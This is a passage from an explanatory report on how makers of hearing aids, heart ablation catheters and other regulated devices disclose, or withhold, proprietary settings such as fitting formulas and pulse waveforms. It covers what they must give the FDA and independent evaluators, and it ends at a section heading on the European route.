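# Disclosure of proprietary configurations to independent evaluators: medical devices, other regulated products and frontier AI

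## What a proprietary configuration is and who evaluates it

A configuration is the combination of settings, parameters, protocols and software version that determines how a particular unit or service behaves. It is proprietary when the product's maker chooses it and keeps it secret. Examples include the amplification curve in a hearing aid, the voltage and timing of the pulses from a heart catheter, the control values in a car engine, and the standing instructions given to an AI model. Two units from the same production line can behave quite differently if they are configured differently, so regulators and outside testers often want to see the settings, while makers often want to keep them from competitors.

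The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a definition of *configuration settings* for computer systems that also works well for other products. NIST defines them as the parameters that people can change in hardware, software or firmware (the code built into a device) and that affect how the system functions or how secure it is. A soldered circuit is not a setting because it cannot be changed, and the colour of an indicator light is usually not one because it does not affect function or security. NIST defines *configuration* more broadly, as the conditions, parameters and specifications by which a system can be described or arranged, which would include the software version.

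### Design, configuration and use protocol

The configuration is the group of settings on which the product runs. People often confuse it with the design and the use protocol. The design consists of the product's parts, its materials and the algorithms it can run. The use protocol is the set of instructions that the maker or a professional body gives operators, covering whom to use the product on, in what order and with what checks. A sequence that the machine stores and runs by itself is part of the configuration, even if it is called a protocol, while a sequence in a manual for a person to follow is part of the use protocol.

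A hearing aid's design is its microphone, processor and tiny loudspeaker. Its configuration is mostly a table of gain, meaning how much the aid amplifies each pitch at each loudness. *Clinical Comparison of a Manufacturer’s Proprietary Fitting Algorithm* (Powers, Branda and Beilin, 2014) repeats a calculation for an aid with 16 channels. A clinician who already knows the right gain to within a 20-decibel window at each key pitch still has 1,430 possible curves to choose from for a single loudness of incoming sound. Instead of working through these by hand, clinicians use a fitting formula, which turns the patient's hearing test into a starting set of gains. Some formulas are public, such as NAL-NL2 from Australia's National Acoustic Laboratories. Most makers also build their own unpublished formula into the fitting software. Professional guidelines set the use protocol, in which the clinician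 puts a thin microphone in the ear canal, measures what the aid delivers there, and adjusts the aid until it meets the target.

A hearing aid's settings alone can change how well the patient hears. *Differences in Word and Phoneme Recognition in Quiet, Sentence Recognition in Noise* (2020) reports a trial in which 24 adults new to hearing aids wore the same devices for four weeks on the maker's secret default and for four weeks on NAL-NL2, a published formula. With NAL-NL2, their median score was 15% higher for words in soft speech and 4% higher at conversational level. Scores for sentences in background noise were about the same, and 79% preferred the NAL-NL2 setting.

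The default may have done worse because the proprietary formula sets lower targets, or because the maker's software misjudged how much sound would reach the eardrum. The investigators used the ear-canal microphone to match the gains to NAL-NL2 but left the default as the software produced it, so the comparison doesn't test the formula alone. Someone with the maker's targets could tell which explanation is right, but an outsider can't.

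Other makers' aids show the gap too. Kruger, Manchaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Target Matching Across Hearing Aid Technology Generations*, measured 29 flagship aids from 11 makers on an acoustic manikin, using one standard hearing-loss profile. On the makers' defaults, the aids missed the NAL-NL2 targets for conversational speech by an average of 5.4 to 6.1 decibels, depending on their release year. After an audiologist adjusted the same devices, the average miss was 0.4 to 0.9 decibels. On their defaults, aids from 2024 and 2025 were not measurably closer to the targets than aids from 2021 and 2022. Missing a published target does not necessarily mean failing a patient, though, and Kruger and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which new users asked for only small changes to the default. Two of the five authors are also affiliated with commercial firms, Hear Advisor and Hearing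 Tracker.

Powers and colleagues, in an article sponsored by the hearing-aid brand Signia, give reasons why makers write their own formulas. A generic formula does not allow for the way a particular processor handles sound, such as how slowly it stops compressing after a loud passage. New users also tend to dislike the amount of high-pitched sound that the published formulas prescribe, and some give up on the aid before they get used to it, so makers start them with less. These are fair reasons for a firm to want its own formula, but they don't explain why it would keep the formula secret, which has to do with intellectual property.

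### Patents, trade secrets and trademarks

Patents protect inventions, trade secrets protect information and trademarks protect signs, according to a guide by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, generally up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A trademark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that shows buyers which firm a product comes from, so it has to be public.

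A combination of publicly known elements can qualify as a trade secret, so a group of settings may be secret even if each value is public. Information about failures can also qualify. WIPO's guide gives the example of unsuccessful efforts to control a drug's side effects, which have value because a competitor who knew of them could avoid repeating them. An evaluator may want the same kind of record, showing which settings the maker tried and dropped, and why.

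Secrecy is also cheap and quick. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets notes that it requires no registration or publication, takes effect immediately and has no time limit. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing, so rivals can read about an invention long before they may lawfully use it. Some valuable information is also not inventive enough to patent. In Mintz's *Can You Keep a Secret?*, lawyers who advise medical device makers say that AI-enabled software and connected devices are often hard to patent. Pooley (2013), in *Trade Secrets*, written when he was a deputy director general of WIPO, said that businesses use secrecy more than any other form of protection.

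Trade secrecy protects less than a patent does. Anyone may discover the secret independently, and may even patent it. In general, anyone may also buy the product, take it apart and use what they learn, although a contract of sale can forbid this in some countries. WIPO therefore considers secrecy better suited to manufacturing processes than to products. Configurations are harder to place because they ship inside the product, but often in software that the buyer cannot read. For example, an audiologist can measure the gain that a hearing aid gives one ear, but it is much harder to recover the rule that sets the gain for every possible ear.

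### Four audiences for disclosure

People arguing about whether a maker should disclose its settings often don't specify to whom. The commercial consequences differ considerably among the four possible audiences.

| Audience | What it can do with the configuration | What happens to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Permit or refuse sale, demand changes | Survives if the regulator may not publish |
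| Evaluator bound to secrecy | Repeat the maker's tests, run new ones, report conclusions | Survives under a confidentiality agreement |
| Customer | Operate the product, compare it with rivals | Survives only while contracts hold and few people know |
| Public | Anything, including copying it | Ends |

The second row relies on the rule that information a firm shares with a partner under a confidentiality agreement still counts as secret, according to WIPO's guide.

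Many rules require disclosure to the regulator but not to the public. Makers usually disclose through a confidential submission, which the regulator may use but not publish. An application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can contain component specifications, manufacturing parameters, testing protocols, control algorithms and source code, according to the firm Mintz. The public gets a summary, and may also get a non-confidential version of some documents, with the protected passages removed. Mintz, which sells advice on avoiding leaks, warns makers of a real risk that redaction errors, computer breaches and short staffing at the FDA could let secrets out.

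Scientists sometimes ask for the settings to be made public as well, and they can have a good reason. Pulse wave velocity is the speed at which the pressure wave from each heartbeat travels along the arteries, and doctors use it as a sign of arterial stiffness. Some devices measure it between the arm and the ankle, then use a formula to estimate the value for the path from neck to groin. The formula matters because the arm-to-ankle reading is 2 to 9 metres per second higher, and the specialists who reviewed the field regard a difference of 1 metre per second as clinically important. In *2024 Recommendations for Validation of Noninvasive Arterial Pulse Wave Velocity Measurement Devices*, which six scientific societies endorsed, Spronck, Terentes-Printzios and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend that makers publish their conversion formulas and that the formulas be validated in independent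 study populations. Showing the formula to a regulator in confidence would not satisfy this recommendation, since its purpose is to let other groups test the formula on other people.

### Who the evaluators are

An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the maker that tests or reviews the product. A regulator, a court or the maker may appoint the evaluator, or the evaluator may work without an appointment. All independent evaluators still need something from the maker.

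Agency staff, such as the FDA's reviewers, have the strongest position because they can keep a product off the market, but they work largely from a file that the maker wrote. Mintz advises its readers to disclose only what a successful submission absolutely needs. This is ordinary legal prudence, but it means a reviewer may not learn of a setting unless a rule or a question calls for it.

Accredited private reviewers do similar work under public authority. In the European Union the main example is the notified body, a private organisation that a member state designates to assess whether medical devices meet EU law. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so the notified body could lose the maker as a client.

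Courts can appoint experts when a dispute depends on how a product works. The maker does not have the final say over who is appointed, but it holds the material, and the experts see only what the judge orders it to produce. WIPO's guide lists the usual safeguards in trade-secret cases: closed hearings, published judgments with the secret passages removed, and "confidentiality clubs", which limit access to a few people. The experts' findings may settle the case without reaching other users of the product.

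Academics are usually not appointed, and they buy or borrow the product and test it from outside. *Reliable Contactless Monitoring of Heart Rate, Breathing Rate, and Breathing Disturbance* (Ravindran, della Monica and colleagues, 2024) compared three sleep monitors, two under the mattress and one at the bedside, with a full clinical recording in 35 people aged 65 to 83. The team had to download the readings through the makers' own interfaces. They found the monitors acceptably accurate, with an average heart-rate error of a little over two beats per minute at most. They could not explain why some readings stayed within a narrow range, why others were far out, or why some data were missing, because the algorithms were "hidden due to their proprietary nature". One monitor gave two different scores for disturbed breathing. The team had to compare 64 nights of data to work out that one score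 was double the other, which the maker could have stated in its documentation. Evaluators call this black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect what happens in between.

Testers sponsored by the maker faced much the same limit as the outside academics. In the 2014 hearing-aid comparison, run at Vanderbilt University with Signia sponsoring the article, twenty experienced users each made 140 comparisons between the maker's own formula and NAL-NL2. There was no average preference. Seven users leaned towards the maker's formula, nine towards NAL-NL2, and four showed no clear leaning. The users did tend to favour whichever setting gave them more low-pitched sound. The investigators could not say how much of this came from the formula itself and how much from a loose fit in the ear, because they could check only the NAL-NL2 setting against ear-canal targets.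 No such targets were available for the proprietary formula.

For any product with secret settings, this leaves several questions:

- What must the maker reveal, to which of the four audiences, and under what protection?
- Do trade-secret law and trademark law give it good grounds for refusing?
- How have the authorities that oversee cars and aircraft, and courts faced with secret software, dealt with the same conflict?
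- Which settings change the behaviour of an AI model, and who can demand to see them or is already allowed to?
- How can an evaluator confirm that the configuration under test is the one that people actually use?

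## Undisclosed pulse settings in heart ablation devices

Pulsed field ablation treats abnormal heart rhythms. A doctor passes a catheter into the heart and destroys small areas of muscle with short, high-voltage electrical pulses. Doctors mostly use it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. The signals that set off atrial fibrillation often start in the pulmonary veins, which carry blood from the lungs to the left upper chamber, so the doctor destroys a ring of tissue around the mouth of each vein to stop the signals from spreading. Older catheters destroy the tissue with heat or cold.

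Makers program the generators that produce the pulses and publish only part of each program. An audiologist who suspects a poor setting can measure a hearing aid's output and correct it, but a heart specialist can't undo a pulse, and may learn only months later, when the abnormal rhythm returns, that the pulses killed too little tissue.

### How the pulses kill heart cells

A cell membrane conducts electricity poorly and has conductive fluid on both sides. When the catheter applies a voltage to the tissue, charged particles gather along the membrane and a much smaller voltage builds up across it. Pores open once this voltage passes a critical value of some hundreds of millivolts, according to *Pulsed field ablation* (Anić, Ivorra and colleagues, 2026), a review of the treatment's engineering. The build-up takes a fraction of a microsecond, and the pores then open within nanoseconds. Ions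 leak through and the cell stops carrying electrical signals. Some cells reseal and recover within minutes, while others never regain their internal balance and die. A vein can therefore seem electrically isolated at the end of the procedure but reconnect later. Two of the review's five authors work for Boston Scientific, which makes Farapulse, the most widely used system.

Whether pores open depends on the electric field strength at the cell, measured in volts per centimetre, and not on the generator's voltage alone. Between two flat parallel plates, the field is the voltage divided by the distance between them. Catheter electrodes are small and irregular, so the field is strongest at their edges and falls quickly with distance. Engineers need a computer simulation to map it.

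The electric field strength needed to kill heart muscle also depends on the waveform, the pattern of the pulses over time. Anić and colleagues found very few animal studies that measured this threshold in the heart and also published the whole waveform. In one of their two rat examples, ten 100-microsecond pulses of a single polarity killed heart muscle at 640 volts per centimetre. In the other, a hundred shorter pulses in ten bursts, each pulse positive for 5 microseconds and negative for 5, needed about 1,200 volts per centimetre. Both waveforms applied voltage for one millisecond in total, so an outsider who knows only that duration can't work out how much tissue died.

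### What the doctor can change

The doctor chooses the catheter, positions it, and triggers an application, which is one run of all the programmed pulses at one spot. On some generators the doctor can also change the output voltage, and a few systems offer a choice between two electrode patterns. The maker generally fixes the rest, including the width, spacing and polarity of the pulses and the number in each application.

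Doctors therefore adjust the dose mainly by changing the number of applications. Abeln, van der Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Comparison of Two Commercially Available Pulsed Field Ablation Systems*, followed 402 patients treated at six hospitals with either Farapulse or Medtronic's PulseSelect. The usual dose for both systems is eight applications per vein, and doctors exceeded it in 60% of Farapulse patients and 68% of PulseSelect patients.

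The recommended minimum number of applications comes largely from the manufacturers, and the evidence behind it is thin. Kühne, Badertscher and colleagues (2026), in *Pulsed field ablation for the interventional treatment of atrial fibrillation*, report that clinical studies have not shown a clear link between the number of applications and how long the isolation lasts. The randomised DOPPIO trial is testing whether more, better-targeted applications keep more patients free of arrhythmia. In the meantime, Kühne and colleagues advise doctors to keep to the maker's protocol and add only a few applications where signals remain. This advice is sensible, but doctors who follow it are relying on pulse settings they can't inspect.

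More applications also increase the risk of harm, because the pulses burst red blood cells as well as heart cells, and the debris can injure the kidneys. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse Field Ablation*, summarise a study of 68 Farapulse patients in which more than 70 applications predicted this damage to the blood, and kidney injury occurred only in patients who had received more than 100. Doctors could work out these Farapulse thresholds without seeing the waveform, but they can't safely apply them to another maker's catheter, where one application means a different voltage, set of pulses and electrode shape.

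### What the makers publish

In April 2026, Kühne and colleagues published a scientific statement of the European Heart Rhythm Association with partner societies from North America, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. They state that waveform parameters "remain mostly undisclosed as proprietary information", and that this makes it hard to compare systems or to learn collectively. Their device tables show how much is publicly known about eleven catheters.

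| Setting | What it affects | In the statement's device tables |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Strength of the field, and heating | Yes, as a voltage or current, sometimes a range |
| Pulse width | Voltage needed: roughly 1–3 kilovolts for microsecond pulses, 8–12 for nanosecond pulses | Only the scale, usually "microseconds" |
| Number of pulses | Depth of the dead tissue, and heating | No, only the seconds per application and, for some, the applications advised |
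| Spacing | Time for heat to disperse between pulses | No |
| Phase | Single-polarity pulses kill more cells for the same energy but cause more muscle contraction and gas bubbles | Yes, "biphasic" (both polarities) |
| Electrode pattern | Bipolar pulses stay between electrodes on the catheter; monopolar pulses run to a pad on the skin and usually reach deeper | Yes |

Abeln and colleagues report that a Farapulse pulse train has five biphasic pulses at 2 kilovolts, and that a PulseSelect train has four at 1.4 to 1.5 kilovolts, timed to the heartbeat. They don't give the pulse widths or the gaps between pulses.

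Kühne and colleagues also deny that pulsed field ablation has "a uniform class effect", meaning that doctors can't assume results from one system apply to the others. The systems differ in waveform, voltage, pulse duration, catheter shape and the way doctors apply them, possibly more than heat-based methods differ from one another. Consistent with this, some systems make patients' muscles contract more than others, and damage to red blood cells varies between systems. Doctors using heat can monitor contact force, temperature and the tissue's electrical resistance as guides to whether an area is permanently dead, but nobody has yet validated an equivalent set of guides for pulses.

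Researchers have been able to test whether pulsed field ablation works even though the pulse settings are undisclosed. In five randomised trials, it kept about as many patients free of arrhythmia as ablation with heat or cold, and took less time. Its largest safety gain concerns the oesophagus, which lies just behind the heart and which heat can injure, often fatally. Kühne and colleagues put the rate of that injury at 0.025% for heat-based and freezing methods. At that rate, more than 500,000 procedures with the Farapulse catheter would have produced at least 125 cases, but doctors have reported no oesophageal fistula, the worst form of the injury, in which a hole forms between the heart and the oesophagus. The committee adds that the true rate may still be above zero.

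Researchers can also compare brands, to a limited extent, without knowing the waveforms. Abeln and colleagues found that doctors isolated every vein with both Farapulse and PulseSelect, that serious complications were rare with both, and that the median procedure time was 13 minutes shorter with Farapulse. Minor bleeding where the catheter entered the body affected 11.9% of Farapulse patients and 1.1% of PulseSelect patients. Farapulse's wider sheath is an obvious possible cause, but the hospitals also differed in how they closed the wound. The study did not randomise patients and followed them for only 30 days, so it can't show which system's isolation lasts longer.

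### One catheter, three waveforms

Medtronic changed the waveform twice during the first human trial of its Sphere-360 catheter, which has an expandable metal lattice at its tip. It had not planned the changes, but the earlier waveforms did not isolate the veins durably enough. *First-in-human clinical series of a novel conformable large-lattice pulsed field ablation catheter* (Reddy, Anter and colleagues, 2024) reports on the trial, which treated 85 patients at three hospitals in the Czech Republic and Lithuania.

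To check whether the treatment had lasted, the doctors invited patients back about two and a half months later to test each vein for returning electrical signals, and sixty agreed.

| Waveform | Patients treated | Application length | Target applications per vein | Veins still isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE1 | 30 | 5.2 seconds | 2 | 82% |
| PULSE2 | 20 | 5.9 seconds | 4 | No separate figure in the article's text |
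| PULSE3 | 35 | 5.9 seconds | 4 | 99% |

Of 238 veins tested, 24 had reconnected, and 23 of those were among the 138 treated with the first two waveforms, so 83% of the veins in that group were still isolated. If the rate was 82% for the first waveform, the missing rate for the second, PULSE2, was probably not much higher, unless very few of its patients came back for testing. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come with the change from PULSE2 to PULSE3. Those two versions had the same application length and target number of applications, and the published differences between them don't explain the improvement.

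The details of the changes made at that point are not public. Reddy and colleagues write that they altered the waveform parameters and the "vectoring" (the path the current takes between electrodes), and they call the changes proprietary. They describe the pulses only as a train of microsecond pulses of 1.3 to 2.0 kilovolts, delivered over five to six seconds. That description and the name Sphere-360 apply to all three versions. The investigators also say that knowledge of how to optimise the treatment is still at an early stage, perhaps in part because the waveforms are proprietary and unknown to most doctors and researchers.

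Even if the full parameters had been disclosed, the trial could not have proved that the waveform made the difference. Each patient received whichever waveform was current, without randomisation, and Medtronic updated the hardware and software during the trial. The doctors also gave more applications per vein as the trial went on, 4.8 on average with PULSE3 against 3.2 with the earlier versions, and they were presumably getting better at using a new device. The one-year results are even weaker evidence, because only 16 of the 35 PULSE3 patients had reached one year. None of the PULSE3 patients had a recurrence, against 24% of the earlier patients, but Reddy and colleagues describe the result as provisional.

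The gain from 82% to 99% is large enough for other developers to want to know what produced it. Medtronic has reason not to tell them, since it paid for the trial and error, and trade-secret law can protect knowledge of failed attempts. Doctors and safety researchers would want the same information to judge whether a stronger effect on the veins brings more heat. Reddy and colleagues say that further animal and clinical studies should measure the thermal effect of PULSE3. The trial recorded no strokes or deaths, but 85 patients are too few to detect a rare harm.

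### Modelling without the waveform

Researchers who lack a maker's waveform can still simulate its catheter. The usual model first calculates the electric field around the electrodes from their shape, the applied voltage and the conductivity of the tissue. It then treats all tissue where the field exceeds a lethal threshold as dead. The only device details needed for the first step are the catheter's geometry and a voltage, both of which an outsider can often get, so researchers can compare how two catheter shapes spread the field or where they concentrate the current. *The future of PFA in cardiac ablation procedures* (Andrade, Asirvatham and colleagues, 2026) reports computational work showing that catheter shape can change current density and the precision of the ablated area.

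The second step requires the waveform because the lethal threshold depends on it. Anić and colleagues know of no formula for converting one waveform's threshold into another's, as engineers can do for heat damage, so the threshold has to be measured for each waveform. They estimate that commercial systems have thresholds somewhere between 300 and 700 volts per centimetre. Away from the electrodes, the field falls inversely with either the distance or its square, depending on the geometry. Using 300 in place of 700 therefore puts the predicted edge of the dead zone about 2.3 or 1.5 times as far from the source, respectively. In the thin wall of the upper chambers, an error that large could mean a gap in the ring or damage to whatever lies behind the heart.

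A modeller who doesn't know the pulse settings can draw conclusions about a lesion's shape but has to guess its depth. FDA researchers have made that guess less uncertain by publishing laboratory measurements on cells for a wide range of waveforms. Full disclosure would not make the models accurate, because monopolar catheters kill tissue considerably deeper in the thick muscle of the lower chambers than the standard model predicts, and researchers don't yet know why.

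### The call for minimum disclosure

Andrade and colleagues report that expert committees now want every published study to disclose a minimum of technical information. The items they name are:

- pulse amplitude
- vectoring, which here means monopolar or bipolar delivery
- duty cycle, the share of the time during which the voltage is on
- total energy delivered

Three of the paper's 13 authors work for Boston Scientific, the market leader. The paper calls the availability of waveform and energy information, and common standards for describing it, a "mandatory first step" towards comparing systems, so at least some of the company's staff are willing to argue publicly for openness.

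These four items would still leave a large gap. The two rat waveforms needed very different fields to kill heart muscle, but they would have the same amplitude, vectoring and duty cycle, and roughly the same energy, if delivered at the same voltage, for the same number of seconds and through the same electrodes. A reader would need the pulse width and phase to tell them apart. The committees' proposed vocabulary goes further than the minimum list by defining a system's "PFA profile" as its disclosable pulse parameters, such as amplitude, width and shape. The request also covers only journal articles, not what makers give regulators in confidence or what the FDA publishes about approved devices.

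Andrade and colleagues themselves raise the best objection to relying on disclosure. Each waveform belongs to a particular catheter, so researchers can't compare two makers' waveforms on one standard catheter. Makers also keep refining their waveforms after launch, so published settings would need a version and a date. Doctors would still need trials that compare whole systems and retest the veins months later, but disclosure would help them interpret those trials and decide which ones to run.

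### Varipulse and strokes

Biosense Webster's Varipulse, a catheter with an adjustable loop, has raised the most prominent safety concern among these devices. The company paused its use in the United States in January 2025. Kühne and colleagues report in a single sentence that evaluation after launch found a "numerically higher early stroke/TIA rate" and that new instructions for use followed. A TIA, or transient ischaemic attack, causes stroke-like symptoms that pass. "Numerically higher" describes a raw difference and does not claim statistical significance. The sentence gives no count of strokes and no cause, and it mentions a change only to the instructions for use, not to the pulse settings.

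Few strokes occurred in the trials before approval, with none among 272 patients in inspIRE and two among 277 in AdmIRE. These rates are within the range of up to 1% that Kühne and colleagues report for pulsed field ablation in general, and registries of heat-based and freezing procedures show similar combined rates of stroke and TIA. Later studies found worse results for Varipulse than for other pulsed field systems. Zhou and colleagues report that it produced substantially more signs of tiny particles or bubbles in the blood and more small brain lesions without symptoms. They add that nobody has confirmed that the particles and bubbles impair thinking or other brain functions.

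The waveform is only one of several possible causes. Pulses heat the blood next to the electrodes, which can make it boil into bubbles or clot. The heating depends on the field, the duty cycle and the pauses between bursts, as well as on how fast the catheter flushes its electrodes with fluid. Andrade and colleagues say some current systems need a high flow rate to avoid heat damage, citing tests on a variable-loop catheter, the same type as Varipulse. Air can also enter while the doctor swaps catheters, and the patient's blood-thinning treatment may be inadequate. An outsider with the full waveform could estimate the heating and test the first explanation, but could not use the waveform to test the other two.

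None of these sources shows that secrecy caused a stroke or that publishing the settings would have prevented one. They do identify slower diagnosis as a harm. Andrade and colleagues argue that when one system has more complications than another, doctors without standard reporting can't determine whether the trouble lies in pulsed field ablation itself or in one maker's waveform or catheter. Biosense Webster could examine its own settings, but doctors using a rival's catheter had no way to check whether theirs ran on similar settings.

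## What medical device makers must disclose, and to whom

Doctors can't see most of the pulse settings of an ablation catheter, but the regulators who decide whether it goes on sale can demand them. How much a maker must file depends on the device's risk, and US law sorts devices into three classes. Makers of class III devices, the riskiest, generally need premarket approval, which the FDA grants only after examining evidence that the device is safe and effective. Medtronic's PulseSelect ablation system is in this class. Most class II devices that need a review go through a lighter one, the 510(k) notification, in which the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

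### The premarket approval application

The FDA's *PMA Application Contents* lists what 21 CFR 814.20 requires in an application for premarket approval. The applicant must describe the device and each of its functional components, its principles of operation, and the properties that matter for diagnosing or treating the disease. The applicant must also explain how it makes the device, in enough detail for someone who knows good manufacturing practice to judge the quality control. The application must include laboratory, animal and human studies. It must also list every published report on the device's safety or effectiveness that the applicant knows of or should know of, including unfavourable ones, and discuss any other relevant data, such as experience from sales abroad. The FDA can also ask for samples and further information.

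The list doesn't mention settings or parameters by name, but if a device works by killing tissue with a pulse, an applicant could hardly describe the properties relevant to treatment without giving the pulse's voltage.

The FDA requires applicants to include required information in every copy of the application even if it is a trade secret, and to identify the trade secrets in at least one copy. An applicant that omits a required item because it doesn't apply to the device must explain the omission in a separate statement, and the FDA can reject the explanation.

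The law firm Mintz advises device makers to disclose only what is necessary, arguing that the FDA "doesn't need every minute detail". The Code of Federal Regulations limits how far a maker can follow this advice. Silence or an omission may count as a false statement of material fact if it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about the device's safety or effectiveness, even if the applicant did not mean to mislead. A maker would therefore run a legal risk by not disclosing that an abandoned waveform had overheated the blood, if that finding was also relevant to the final version. Leaving out a waveform that merely worked less well would probably carry less legal risk, so the FDA may not get the full record of rejected settings that an evaluator would like.

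### The 510(k) notification

In a 510(k), the maker has to show how its device resembles or differs from similar products and support this with data. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information required in a premarket notification submission*, that information "may include" the materials, the design and the energy the device is expected to deliver, so a maker doesn't automatically have to state the energy, let alone the pulse pattern behind it.

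The FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* calls for enough detail to determine whether the device is substantially equivalent to the one it is compared with. If a submission falls short, the agency can request more information, and it treats the submission as withdrawn if the maker doesn't answer within 30 days. The maker must also declare that, to the best of its knowledge, the submission is truthful and omits no material fact.

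Even a complete 510(k) has a narrower scope than a premarket approval application. The maker has to show that its settings don't make the device less safe or effective than the older device it is compared with, but not that they are the best settings available.

### Settings in the software file

In many devices the settings are values in software, and the FDA has separate guidance on software documentation, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). The guidance is not legally binding, but reviewers can request any further information they need. It recommends Enhanced documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, judged before any protective measures, and Basic documentation otherwise. In the FDA's examples, a forehead thermometer needs Basic documentation and a hospital ventilator needs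 Enhanced. The FDA generally recommends Enhanced for class III devices.

At both the Basic and Enhanced documentation levels, the maker should submit a software requirements specification. This is the document most likely to contain the configuration, since the FDA expects it to cover "all ranges, limits, defaults, and specific values that the software will accept". At the Enhanced level, the maker should also submit the software design specification, which explains how the program carries out those requirements. At the Basic level, the maker keeps the design specification in its own files unless the FDA asks for it.

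The FDA also asks for a history of tested software versions. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023) tells makers that each entry should give the date, the version number and a brief description of the changes. The last entry should be the version that will go on sale, with an assessment of any differences from the tested version. Deoras was then an assistant director of the FDA team that covers cardiac ablation devices. If Medtronic made its three Sphere-360 waveforms by changing software, such a history would give the FDA a dated list of the changes described as proprietary in the published trial report.

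Source code is not among the ten kinds of document that Fulmer and colleagues list. Some submissions include it, according to Mintz, but the FDA can review a device using documents about the code, without reading the code.

### Following the pulse voltage

The FDA approved PulseSelect on 13 December 2023. Medtronic's application is confidential, but the rules and guidance show where such an application should state the voltage, and the FDA's public summary shows which details were released.

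| Part of the file | What it should contain about voltage | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | The voltage, as a property relevant to treatment | FDA |
| Software requirements | The set value and the limits the software accepts | FDA |
| Software design | How the generator produces and controls the voltage | FDA |
| Risk file | What could happen if the voltage is wrong, and the safeguards | FDA |
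| Public summary | 1500 volts, measured from baseline to peak | Anyone |

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2023) states that the 1,500 volts shown on the PulseSelect generator's screen is measured from baseline to peak, and that the pulses are bipolar and biphasic. A biphasic pulse that swings equally far in both directions covers 3,000 volts from one extreme to the other, so a comparison with a rival device whose maker quoted the full swing could be wrong by a factor of two.

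The summary also lists what the user can do with the generator: charge it, deliver a low-voltage test pulse to see whether a nearby nerve responds, start the ablation, and check the system's status. The list doesn't include changing the voltage, so the doctor can read it but apparently can't adjust it.

The public gets software test results in much less detail than the FDA does. The summary names the parts of the software that Medtronic tested, including the one that works with the chips controlling the therapy, and concludes that testing "confirmed acceptable results to all software requirements". Readers can't tell from this how far the voltage could drift before the software would fail a requirement.

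The animal studies are more informative. In one, Medtronic treated six pigs with pulses and two with heat, then looked for damage over four weeks. Medtronic doubled the standard number of ablation sites around one vein and found no harmful effects in the tissue. This gives outsiders some evidence of a safety margin for repeated applications, although six pigs are too few to detect a rare harm.

Voltage is one of the better-documented settings of ablation catheters, but predicting how much tissue will die also requires knowing the rest of the waveform.

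The summary gives the date of the advisory panel's recommendation as "None", so the FDA seems to have decided without a public panel. The people who could assess this device's full configuration were therefore mainly the agency's own reviewers.

### What the FDA releases on request

Until the FDA decides on an application, it generally can't release the contents, or reveal that the application exists unless its existence is already public. After the decision, it must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can also release test protocols, complaints, reports of adverse reactions and correspondence, after removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Manufacturing methods and quantitative formulas normally stay secret.

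No separate rule covers a device's settings. Whether the FDA can release them depends on whether they count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information, which courts have addressed in freedom-of-information cases. If the FDA permanently rejects an application or the maker abandons it, unpublished safety data also become available, but trade secrets do not. The settings of a rejected or abandoned device could therefore remain secret even though nobody is selling it.

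A file on a home dialysis machine shows what a member of the public receives. In December 2014 the FDA emailed NxStage Medical questions about its 510(k) for using the machine overnight, and the company replied a week later. The FDA released the reply in September 2018, in response to a request with a 2017 reference number. In the opening paragraph of the released copy, *K141752 NxStage System One* (2014), NxStage says the FDA's questions appear in bold, followed by the company's answers. After that paragraph comes a series of stamps reading "Confidential and Proprietary Information". The FDA withheld the questions as well as the answers, so the reader can't tell which aspects of the machine worried the reviewer.

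The FDA released much of the appendix, a draft supplement to the user guide, even though NxStage had labelled it confidential. It includes some settings that users need, such as the required maximum pressure limit of above 600 millimetres of mercury for a separate pump for blood-thinning medicine, and it names two pumps validated for use with the machine. An outside engineer could check whether another pump meets these requirements, but could not find out what the FDA had asked about them.

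### Master files: secrets the applicant never sees

Sometimes a device maker doesn't know the whole configuration because a supplier won't reveal how a part or service works. The supplier can instead send that information directly to the FDA in a confidential device master file. The FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that this protects suppliers' secrets while allowing reviewers to evaluate the finished device. A master file can cover materials, subassemblies, packaging, sterilisation, or data from laboratory and clinical studies.

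The process has four steps:

1. The supplier submits its file to the FDA and receives a reference number.
2. It gives its customer, the device maker, a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file.
3. The device maker includes the letter in its own application.
4. The FDA reads both files together, and may inspect the supplier's factory.

The supplier can't withdraw its permission after the FDA has relied on the file and approved the device.

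This arrangement could let a catheter maker use another company's pulse generator without learning how the generator shapes its pulses. It gives the FDA a fuller view than either company has, but the device maker's application can suffer if the supplier's file is incomplete or wrong. If the supplier later changes the part, the device maker may be selling something different from what the FDA approved, so the FDA says suppliers need to notify their customers before making changes. Doctors and outside researchers gain nothing directly, because a master file is subject to the same public-disclosure rules as the rest of the application.

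### Private reviewers bound to secrecy

The FDA also lets accredited private organisations review some 510(k) notifications. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide. Under the U.S. Code, accredited reviewers can't make or sell devices, be owned by a device company or have financial ties to one. They must treat everything they receive, as well as their own reports and recommendations, as proprietary information. They must certify that their reports reflect the data they reviewed, and disclose each year how well they have complied with the rules on conflicts of interest.

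The maker chooses its reviewer from at least two that the FDA offers and negotiates the fee it pays, so the reviewer, like a notified body, has an incentive to please the maker. The FDA's power to overrule recommendations, make site visits and withdraw accreditation counters that incentive, but outsiders can't check the reviewer's reasoning if the report is secret.

The programme excludes class III devices, so a private reviewer could not have assessed PulseSelect. It also generally excludes permanent implants and devices that sustain life. Its legal authority ends on 1 October 2027 unless Congress extends it, as Congress has done several times.

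### The European route

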